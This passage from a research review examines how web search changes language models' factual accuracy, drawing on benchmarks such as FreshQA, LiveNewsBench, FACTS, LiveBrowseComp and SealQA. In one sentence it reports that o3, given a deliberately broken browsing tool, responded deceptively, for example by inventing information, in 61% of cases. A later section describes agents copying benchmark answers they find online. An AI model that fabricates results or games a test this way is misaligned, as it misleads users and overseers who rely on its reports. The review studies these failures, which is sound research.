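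FreshQA has since become a weaker test of search, because newer models can answer most of its questions without it. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested models on the latest version of FreshQA without internet access. GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.3%, close to what GPT-4 had reached with search in 2023. Both still missed more than half of the fast-changing questions, scoring 47.4% and 46.8%.

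More recent training data is one likely reason for the improvement. FreshQA also keeps the same questions and updates only the answers, many of which change slowly or predictably. An old answer can become right again. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama when they wrote, but had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly from outdated information.

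### Live tests on recent news

*LiveNewsBench* avoids this problem by replacing its questions every few months. A program collects news articles about major events, and GPT-5.1 writes questions that need facts from more than one article. The main results cover 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Each model could make up to five searches through Tavily and visit up to five pages.

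| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |

The model that did best without search gained less from search than the weakest model did. Some of the correct answers given without search were good guesses. For example, several models correctly inferred that the CIA was the US agency that had struck a dock in Venezuela.

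The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% with OpenAI's search service, 16 points more than with the researchers' agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 82.0% with the researchers' agent to 40.0% with Anthropic's service. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about the reasons, because neither company reveals enough about how its service works.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested even fresher facts in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On 14 days in February 2026, they had a model write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages, for a total of 2,100 questions. With search, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The best systems scored about 60% in 2022 on RealTimeQA, an earlier test that used weekly news quizzes.

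These results also give a rough idea of the indexing delay, because a chatbot can score above 90% on same-day stories only if its search service usually has the facts within hours. Three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, so they must have found most of the answers on other sites. Less prominent news could take longer to appear.

However, multiple-choice questions make the task easier. In a check on one later day, accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the chatbots answered without options. With search turned off, they scored 51% to 61% on the multiple-choice US and Canadian questions, far above the 20% expected from random guessing. Turning search on added 31 to 46 points.

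Most of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find the right page. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it used a page on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a model answered from English pages that gave 10–12%. Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages.

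Questions with false premises also remain difficult. When Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail of a real story so that the question contained a mistake, the scores of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

Both news tests mostly measure whether a system can find a new fact. They are less informative about facts that replace an older answer, and *LiveNewsBench* deliberately leaves out questions whose answers may change. *LiveSearch* (2026) contains such questions about finance. Its questions refer to "the most recent trading day" instead of a fixed date, and each comes with a small program that fetches the correct answer from a data service. Running these programs every day keeps the reference answers current without a person or language model rewriting them.

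### When a model keeps its old answer

A current page helps only if the model uses it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how often models fail to use the text they are given, with 450 questions, mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. Five models first answered from memory. Then, in a new conversation, they received the same question after a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

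The models switched answers less often when the conversation included their own earlier answer and the user said that a new source disagreed. In that setup, Claude switched 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Both switched only about 71% of the time on the third of the questions with the most popular subjects. DeepSeek V3 switched least often, in 53.4% of all cases.

Switching was a mistake here because the new sentence was false, but it is right when a fact has changed. To tell these cases apart, a model that sees only one sentence can do little more than judge whether the sentence is plausible. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, rejected the claim that an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

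Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts the answer they remember. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the text, because a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name. But the models had also changed in those three years, which may explain part of the difference.

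Instructions had the largest effect in the new experiment. Models instructed to use only the document followed it essentially every time, while those instructed to use their own knowledge still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A developer can therefore instruct a model to rely more on search results, but this also makes it more likely to repeat false claims from a page.

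An instruction may not be enough for every task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that on tasks that required following a text, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the text contradicted its memory.

Facts that change may be especially hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) explains that the training data can contain several answers to the same question, so the model can learn conflicting answers. An earlier study that Jeripity Venkata cites found that models resisted new text more for facts that change over time, but the correlation was weak, at 0.27. The new experiment used stable facts, so it can't show whether changing facts are harder to correct.

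In the BBC test, judges attributed errors in only 123 of the 12,600 answers (about 1%) to a model answering from memory instead of using what it had found. This suggests that memory is a minor problem for breaking news, though the rate could be higher for questions with a well-known older answer.

### Old pages and missing dates

Search engines don't rank pages by date alone, so an old page can appear above a new one. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected Google's top ten results for 200 queries asking for product rankings, 100 about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. The typical page was 130 days old for electronics and 493 days old for cars. The pages that Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited for the same queries were newer, with median ages of 62 and 148 days.

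These ages cover only pages where a program could find a date. For Google's results, that was 61.5% of the electronics pages and 44.3% of the car pages. A system that sorts results by the dates on the pages would have no date to use for more than half of those car pages.

The date on a page can also be misleading, because it may show when someone last edited the page even if nobody rechecked the old facts. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes confused the date of an event with the date of the article, or the date of a decree with that of the vote before it. Their judges labeled only 1.8% of the errors as confusion about time, but the researchers think the true share is higher because many such mistakes ended up in other categories.

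### An example with a new office-holder

One of FreshQA's sample questions is "Who is the CEO of Twitter". On 20 June 2023, the correct answer was Linda Yaccarino, who had taken over early that month. Jack Dorsey had led the company until November 2021, followed by Parag Agrawal and then, from October 2022, Elon Musk. A model with a September 2021 cutoff or a system with a 2018 snapshot would probably name Dorsey.

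A search engine could return all the information needed and still leave the model with a difficult choice. The five results below are invented, but they describe real changes of CEO.

| Rank | Date shown | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A profile describes Musk as CEO |
| 2 | 28 October 2022 | Musk has taken over and dismissed Agrawal |
| 3 | 15 June 2023 | A list of technology leaders, written in January and lightly edited since, includes Musk as CEO |
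| 4 | 6 June 2023 | Yaccarino has started as CEO |
| 5 | 12 May 2023 | Yaccarino will replace Musk in about six weeks |

A model would answer Musk whether it used the top result, the most common answer, or the page with the newest date. Three of the five pages present Musk as the current CEO, and the newest date is only the date of the edit. The fifth result has the right name, but six weeks from 12 May is 23 June, so a model that relied on it would still give Musk as the CEO on the day of the question.

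To answer correctly, the model has to recognize that the fourth page reports a change, while the third only mentions the CEO in passing and may be repeating old information. A search agent could confirm the change by searching for Yaccarino's name. FreshPrompt makes only one search, so the model would have to answer from these five results.

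## How much more accurate are models with web access?

Web access usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but how much depends on what the model already knows. For a strong model writing about well-known subjects, web access prevents less than one false claim in a hundred. For obscure events of the past few months, it can raise accuracy from under 2% to about 40%. The cleanest way to measure the gain is to ask one model the same questions with and without web access, then grade both sets of answers by the same rules.

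### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the GPT-5 models, includes such a test, using three sets of prompts that call for long answers. LongFact-Concepts covers broad ideas, LongFact-Objects covers specific things such as people and places, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. The table shows the share of false claims in answers from gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, and from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

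| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

OpenAI published these values in two crowded bar charts, but readers can check which model each value belongs to. According to the card, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets, with or without browsing. No other pair of models in the chart without browsing fits that description. For the chart with browsing, Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists the same six values as OpenAI.

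Browsing removed about three quarters of both models' errors in biographies, and between 24% and 43% of their errors on the LongFact prompts. This difference probably arises because biographies are full of dates, job titles and places that appear in few texts, while explanations of broad ideas appear in many. On biographies, o3's accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points and the other model's by 2.7, because o3 made far more errors without browsing.

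A better model helped even more than browsing. On every set, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing. A small model with search had earlier beaten closed-book Gopher, but those two models came from the same family and period.

An error rate per claim can make the problem look small. If an answer contains n claims, and each has the same independent chance e of being false, the chance of at least one error is

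1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At gpt-5-thinking's per-claim error rates on biographies, about 31% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one error without browsing, and 10% would with it. These estimates assume that errors are independent, but errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true shares are probably lower.

The measurement also depends on the grader, which was o3 itself. It listed the factual claims in each answer, and other instances of o3 looked them up on the web in groups of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. A model that browses may read the same pages as the grader and repeat their mistakes, which the grader would then accept. This could make browsing look somewhat more helpful than it is.

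OpenAI compared the verdicts of a similar grader, used on real ChatGPT conversations, with people's verdicts and found 75% agreement. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and judged that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people had. Even so, a difference between 1.1% and 0.7% is hard to trust when the grader and human checkers disagree on a quarter of claims. The drop from 24.2% to 5.7% is much too large to be explained by this disagreement.

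### Figures with browsing always on

Many of the error rates that companies publish for real conversations come only from tests with browsing on. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were wrong. Both models could browse, so the difference reflects the change of model and doesn't show how much browsing helps. These rates do suggest that error rates of 1% or less on public prompts are too optimistic for ordinary use.

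The same problem applies to some of the figures for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that 6.2% of its responses contained an error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says that search was on and that other models, which can also be wrong, detected the errors. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were false in each of five fields, including law, finance and current news. These figures are useful for judging the finished product, but they don't show how much browsing contributes to its accuracy.

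Later reports compare new models with old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI doesn't state there whether either model could browse. In the main test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use either.

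Search can also fail, and the model's accuracy then depends on whether it admits the failure. OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool and gave models questions that required it. o3 responded deceptively, such as by making up information, in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. Tests in which search always works leave out this source of error.

### The FACTS tests of search and memory

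When each company tests its own model with its own search service, a difference in scores may come from the model or the search service. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 15 models with the same search tool, the Brave Search API. Any remaining difference should come from how well the models search, read and remember.

The test, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions. People wrote 328 of them, choosing facts that a single web search would not reveal. Cheng and colleagues generated 1,200 from Wikipedia and 356 from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. One of these asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. To reach the answer, *Grave of the Vampire*, a model has to identify the creator, find the films and compare their dates. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash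 could answer without search.

A separate test, FACTS Parametric, measures how well models answer from memory alone. Its 2,104 questions reflect what users ask about, but the researchers favored less common topics and kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer from memory. The table shows results for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Memory test | Search test | Searches per question |
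|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 4.28 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 4.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 3.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 3.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 3.64 |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure the gain from search. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, may have benefited from search even though its two scores are nearly equal.

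The 15 models ranked differently on the memory and search tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on memory and thirteenth on search, while GPT-5 mini came second to last on memory and seventh on search. The gap between the best and worst models was about 61 points on memory and 24 on search. A model that stores few facts can apparently still be good at finding them, so a cheap model with a low memory score may still be a good choice for a developer who will always supply search results.

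Searching more often did not reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash searched about equally often, 3.39 and 3.38 times per question, but Gemini 3 Pro had the best score and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, 60.0%. Part of the difference between models comes from how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4%. When they did answer, they were right about equally often, 88.2% and 87.6% of the time.

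Good scores on FACTS Search do not show that a model needs the open web. Nearly two thirds of the questions came from Wikipedia, so a recent snapshot with a good retriever might answer many of them. It might also answer many questions in the memory test, since Cheng and colleagues required a Wikipedia page to support every answer. Some correct answers in the search test may also come from memory, because the researchers did not require the facts to be missing from the models' training data, which they couldn't guarantee for every model.

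### Why a strong model may gain little

Search can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly without search. Search fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. The gain in accuracy is then

gain = (1 − a) · f − a · b

If a search tool corrects 70% of a model's wrong answers and makes 2% of its right answers wrong, a model that starts at 30% accuracy gains about 48 percentage points. A model that starts at 95% gains only 1.6 points, and one that starts at 98% loses about half a point. These results differ only because the models start at different accuracies. On well-known facts, a strong model has few wrong answers for the tool to correct and many right answers that it could make wrong.

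Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern with CompactDS, their stored collection of web pages, books, papers and other text. With passages from this collection, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.3% to 55.1% on average across their exam and mathematics benchmarks, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B improved only from 68.8% to 71.2%. On GPQA, the larger model got worse in all three science subjects, falling from 50.8% to 45.4% in chemistry. But it gained 7.6 points on MMLU Pro, so a strong model can still benefit where it has more room to improve.

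The accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ 32B was higher with live Google results than with the stored collection, rising from 58.1% to 63.1% on a harder selection of GPQA questions. On 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 91.0% to 94.0%, which is a third fewer errors.

Small models have more room to improve with web access. OpenAI tested its models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The largest, gpt-5-thinking, answered 55% correctly, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, and the smallest, gpt-5-thinking-nano, 11%. Search could therefore add at most 45 points for the largest model and 89 for the smallest.

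Accuracy scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. Two small OpenAI models had almost the same SimpleQA accuracy, 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for the older o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of the questions wrong and declined about half, whereas o4-mini answered 75% wrong and almost never declined. If search raised both to 80% accuracy, their gains would look nearly identical. The gain would be much more valuable to users of o4-mini, because search would replace false answers with true ones, whereas for gpt-5-thinking-mini it would mostly replace "I don't know" with answers.

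### Rare facts and questions with several steps

Models store some facts badly, such as references to scientific papers. Few texts mention any one paper, and an error in the authors, title or year makes the whole reference wrong. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* cites a test by the researcher Asai, in which GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. Search should make such errors easy to prevent, because a program can look up the title and compare the details.

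Questions with several steps are harder to predict. If a question requires n facts, and a model gets each one right with probability m from memory or s with search, the gain is

sⁿ − mⁿ

assuming that the steps are independent. The table shows what happens if m is 50% and s is 90%.

| Facts needed | From memory | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 56 points |
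| 5 | 3% | 59% | 56 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 35 points |

As questions require more steps, the accuracy gain from web access first grows, because a model relying on memory is more likely to get at least one step wrong, and then shrinks, because a model that searches also becomes more likely to do so. In practice the steps aren't independent, since a wrong name in the first step misdirects every later search, although an agent may notice the mistake and go back.

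When Cheng and colleagues built the two-step questions for FACTS Search, the Gemini models of the time answered 30% of them without search and 38% with it. If both steps were equally hard and independent, search raised the chance of getting each step right only from about 55% to 62%. Current models would probably gain more, since all 15 on the leaderboard scored at least 60% on the full search test, which has many two-step questions.

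### Do agents search, or confirm what they remember?

A high score on a search benchmark may come largely from the model's memory. An agent can guess the answer, search for it by name and report success, even if it could not have found the answer from the clues alone. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how often this happens.

The researchers first gave six models older benchmarks with all tools removed. They counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, which helps a model that guesses. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without tools and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek gained 49.4, so their final scores were only about three points apart, although search had contributed far more to DeepSeek's.

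Tools helped less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Three of the models gained only 5.8, 8.0 and 9.0 points, perhaps because reasoning is often the harder part of those questions.

The researchers attribute the closed-book scores mainly to the broad knowledge that models pick up in training. MiniMax M2.5's result makes this explanation a little doubtful. Larger models usually store more facts, but MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp even though it is the smallest open-weight model in the paper, with 230 billion parameters compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest. It may have been trained on similar questions, or on BrowseComp's own questions and answers, and a closed-book test can't distinguish these possibilities.

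In a second experiment, the researchers deleted every document that supported the right answer, then let the agents search the rest. They used the fixed document collection of *BrowseComp-Plus* because they couldn't delete pages from the live web. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their guesses and fail when they find no confirmation. They traced the origin of each query and found that more than half were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When a search returned a document with the right evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

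These findings can be read more favorably. Many users would want an agent to drop a remembered answer if it can't find any support for it, even though the test counts this as a failure. The makers of the collection had also chosen some of the remaining documents because they look relevant but are not. Searching for a guess by name is a sensible way to test it. If the agents had relied on memory alone, their scores would have stayed near 26%, so the drop also shows how strongly search results affect their answers.

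### Questions too new to remember

To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software security flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out events that had attracted wide attention. Each question had to combine several clues, and its answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results. Three people then tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within half an hour. Other checkers looked for older pages with the same information and rejected questions that didn't depend on recent facts.

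No model reached 2% accuracy without search. The table shows the average accuracy over four attempts for eight of the 11 models when they could search Google through Serper, open pages and run code.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% |
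| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The paper's summary gives the drop in scores from BrowseComp to the new questions as 25 to 40 points, but in the full results it ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29. DeepSeek V3.2 came last on BrowseComp but beat five of the other six open-weight models on the new questions.

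The drop could mean that the new questions are harder. To check, the researchers had a separate group of people try questions from both sets using only web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each set. This is good evidence that the two sets are equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for agents, because a person with an ordinary browser can use a website's own search form or filters, while these agents had only Google results and extracted page text. Recent security notices and match records may be easier to reach through such forms.

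Current agents score lower on the new test than on BrowseComp, partly because the models already knew some of the BrowseComp answers. The new test also gives the clearest evidence that search improves accuracy. GPT-5.4 gained at least 41 points from its tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at least 39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at least 38, and memory can explain almost none of these gains.

### When search finds the test's own answers

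Web access creates another problem for public benchmarks, because the questions and their answers are often online. Researchers share datasets on sites such as Hugging Face and print examples in papers, and students post exam questions with solutions. If a model finds such a page during the test, it can copy the answer. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which the answers were in the training data, it can raise the score of a model trained before the benchmark existed.

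Lyu and colleagues measured how filtering the search results changed scores in their Google pipeline with Llama 3.1 8B. They deleted every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question and blocked all pages from huggingface.co. The table shows the scores without search, with unfiltered search, and with filtered search.

| Questions | No search | Google, unfiltered | Google, filtered |
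|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% |

After filtering, the apparent gain from search fell from 6.6 points to 3.0 on MMLU Pro and from 4.2 to 1.6 on MMLU. The change on GPQA amounts to only about six questions, so it could be chance.

The true gain may be higher than the filtered scores suggest, because the filter removes pages that would be fair to use, such as a textbook page that explains a problem in the same words. It may also be lower, because the filter misses reworded copies and works one paragraph at a time. If a website prints a question in one paragraph and the solution in the next, the filter deletes the question but may leave the solution.

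Search agents make the problem harder to control because they can run many searches and follow links to pages no one thought to block. For a test on errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to check the browsing records for signs of cheating, and reviewed every flagged case by hand. This is practical for that test's 108 questions but would be slow for thousands.

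New questions avoid the problem only for a while. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* were too recent for the models to remember, but the dataset is now on Hugging Face. An agent tested today might find the dataset itself, so a high score would be weaker evidence that the agent can search.

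## What errors does the open web bring in?

Searching the web can lead a language model to get a question wrong that it would have got right without searching. A page may look relevant without containing the answer, contradict another page, or repeat another page's mistake. It may also be unchecked text generated by a language model, or someone may have published it to deceive. These problems need different defences, and most defences also discard some useful text. Wikipedia has versions of all these problems, and they remain in any snapshot of it.

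### Questions whose search results mislead

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents 254 questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Each took more than an hour to write and review. The hardest 111 form a subset called Seal-0, and GPT-4.1 and several other models failed each of these in all 10 to 15 attempts. The table shows accuracy on all 254 questions. Some models used ChatGPT's own search, and others received Google results through FreshPrompt, the single-search method described earlier.

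| Model | Search method | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | ChatGPT | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | FreshPrompt | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreshPrompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |

Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, mostly by introducing errors on questions the model could already answer. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on those whose answers change quickly. Qwen3 could answer few of the questions without search, so search results could not lower its accuracy much.

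The way a model searches matters too. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from ChatGPT's search but lost 0.4 with FreshPrompt's single search.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Another table in the paper shows a smaller drop for DeepSeek-R1, from 19.3% to 15.4%, and the tables are inconsistent on whether search helped o3-mini. GPT-5's score may also be too high, because Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions online.

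*SealQA* uses questions chosen to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how often ordinary searches mislead a model. Bad pages are also only part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% of the questions correctly even when it was given only the correct page. On a sample of 50 questions, five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8%, compared with 28.0% for o3.

### Text that resembles an answer

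Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage p misleads a model on a question q. They told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer, then calculated

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability the model gives to that reply. A passage with a score of 0.9 would lead the model to attempt an answer 90% of the time when it should decline.

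The researchers then gave seven models the correct passage for Natural Questions items, together with one irrelevant passage. Irrelevant passages with a distraction score below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and those above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with the more distracting passages. Passages that misled one model tended to mislead the others.

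A page that corrects a mistake can lead a model to repeat it, because the wrong answer appears next to the words of the question. For example, a small Falcon model was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, but a distracting passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the model gave that film as its answer.

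Amiraz and colleagues took their passages from a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot or had a language model write them, so using an encyclopedia doesn't prevent this error. The web probably makes it more common, because a larger collection contains more passages that nearly match.

Re-ranking is the obvious defence, but Amiraz and colleagues found that it raised the average distraction score of the irrelevant passages that remained in the top five. The irrelevant passages that a good re-ranker still ranks highly are the ones that look most like answers, and these are also the most likely to mislead the language model.

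Training the reader on distracting passages worked better. Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.3% of a Natural Questions test correctly before training, 46.9% after training on ordinary retrieved passages, and 49.4% after training on highly distracting ones. When none of the passages contained the answer, training on highly distracting passages raised accuracy from 12.8% to 32.0%, because the model had learned to ignore the text and rely on memory. But when a good passage was present, the model scored 59.8%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training.

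### Do more results or longer reasoning help?

More results raise the chance that one of them contains the answer, but they also give the reader more to sort through. Ignoring answers from memory, accuracy is roughly

accuracy = recall@k × (share answered correctly when the answer is present)

Suppose that going from 5 to 20 passages raises recall from 70% to 85%, but lowers the model's accuracy when the passages contain the answer from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy then falls from 56% to 51%. With FreshPrompt, GPT-4 did better with 15 results than with one, presumably because the gain in recall outweighed the loss in reading accuracy.

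Pham and colleagues measured the reading loss alone by always including one page with the answer and varying the number of misleading pages. The table shows accuracy when the page with the answer came first.

| Model | 12 misleading pages | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The newer GPT-4.1 mini lost little, while the other two nearly stopped working. The best number of results therefore depends on the reader.

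A long prompt may be hard for a model to read even if nothing in it is misleading. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of similar but unhelpful passages, using small models. With only the correct passage, Phi-2 scored 52.5% exact match. Adding 19 similar passages without the answer cut this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of those with unrelated passages, which kept the prompt about as long, raised the score only to 30.5%. The similarity of the passages therefore caused some of the 28-point loss, but most of it must have come from the extra length, the four similar passages that remained, or both.

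Longer reasoning did not reliably help on Seal-0. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suspect that long reasoning can build on misleading text. But o4-mini's decline amounts to two questions out of 111, so these results are better evidence that extra reasoning doesn't solve the problem than that it lowers accuracy.

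*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found a clearer trade-off. More reasoning consistently improved accuracy on questions that had an answer, but made models less likely to decline to answer questions that didn't. Search had the same effect, raising answer accuracy by 24.0% on average and lowering the accuracy of abstention by 12.8%.

### Pages that contradict each other

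Two pages can disagree without either being wrong. For example, pages about two different Springfields may give different opening dates for "the Springfield library". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) argues that ambiguity and misinformation need different treatment. A good answer here would include both dates but leave out any false claims.

When one page is wrong, the model has to decide which to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the named source affects this choice. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or company that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Since the subjects were fictional, the models could not know the answer. The researchers then measured how much the probability of answer A changed when they named a source for each table:

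source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model gave A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when a government agency supported A and a social media user supported B, the source preference would be 15 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All of them leaned toward newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

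Models therefore take account of the source, at least when the rest of the text is identical. On real pages, other features may matter more. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that models favoured pages that seemed closely relevant to the question and gave less weight to signs of credibility such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A page that repeats the question's wording can have an advantage over a more carefully written one.

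Asking a model to judge how trustworthy each document is before it rewrites its answer has had little measured benefit. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Cross-checking looks more promising. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a system that develops written instructions for an agent by testing them. Its instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 on Seal-0 included considering other readings of the question, checking several sources and confirming that the answer was complete before stopping. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%, a gain of at most about a dozen questions. The instructions combined several changes, so the part of the gain due to cross-checking is unknown. Exhaustive searching also takes more time and more paid searches.

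Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with the added option "Can't be answered", which was the right response because nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct. With no sources named, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59.4%.

### Copied mistakes that look like confirmation

Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and a page makes the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One page multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the claim becomes 80% likely. Three independent pages multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes the claim more than 98% likely. If two of the pages copied the third, they add nothing, and the claim is still 80% likely.

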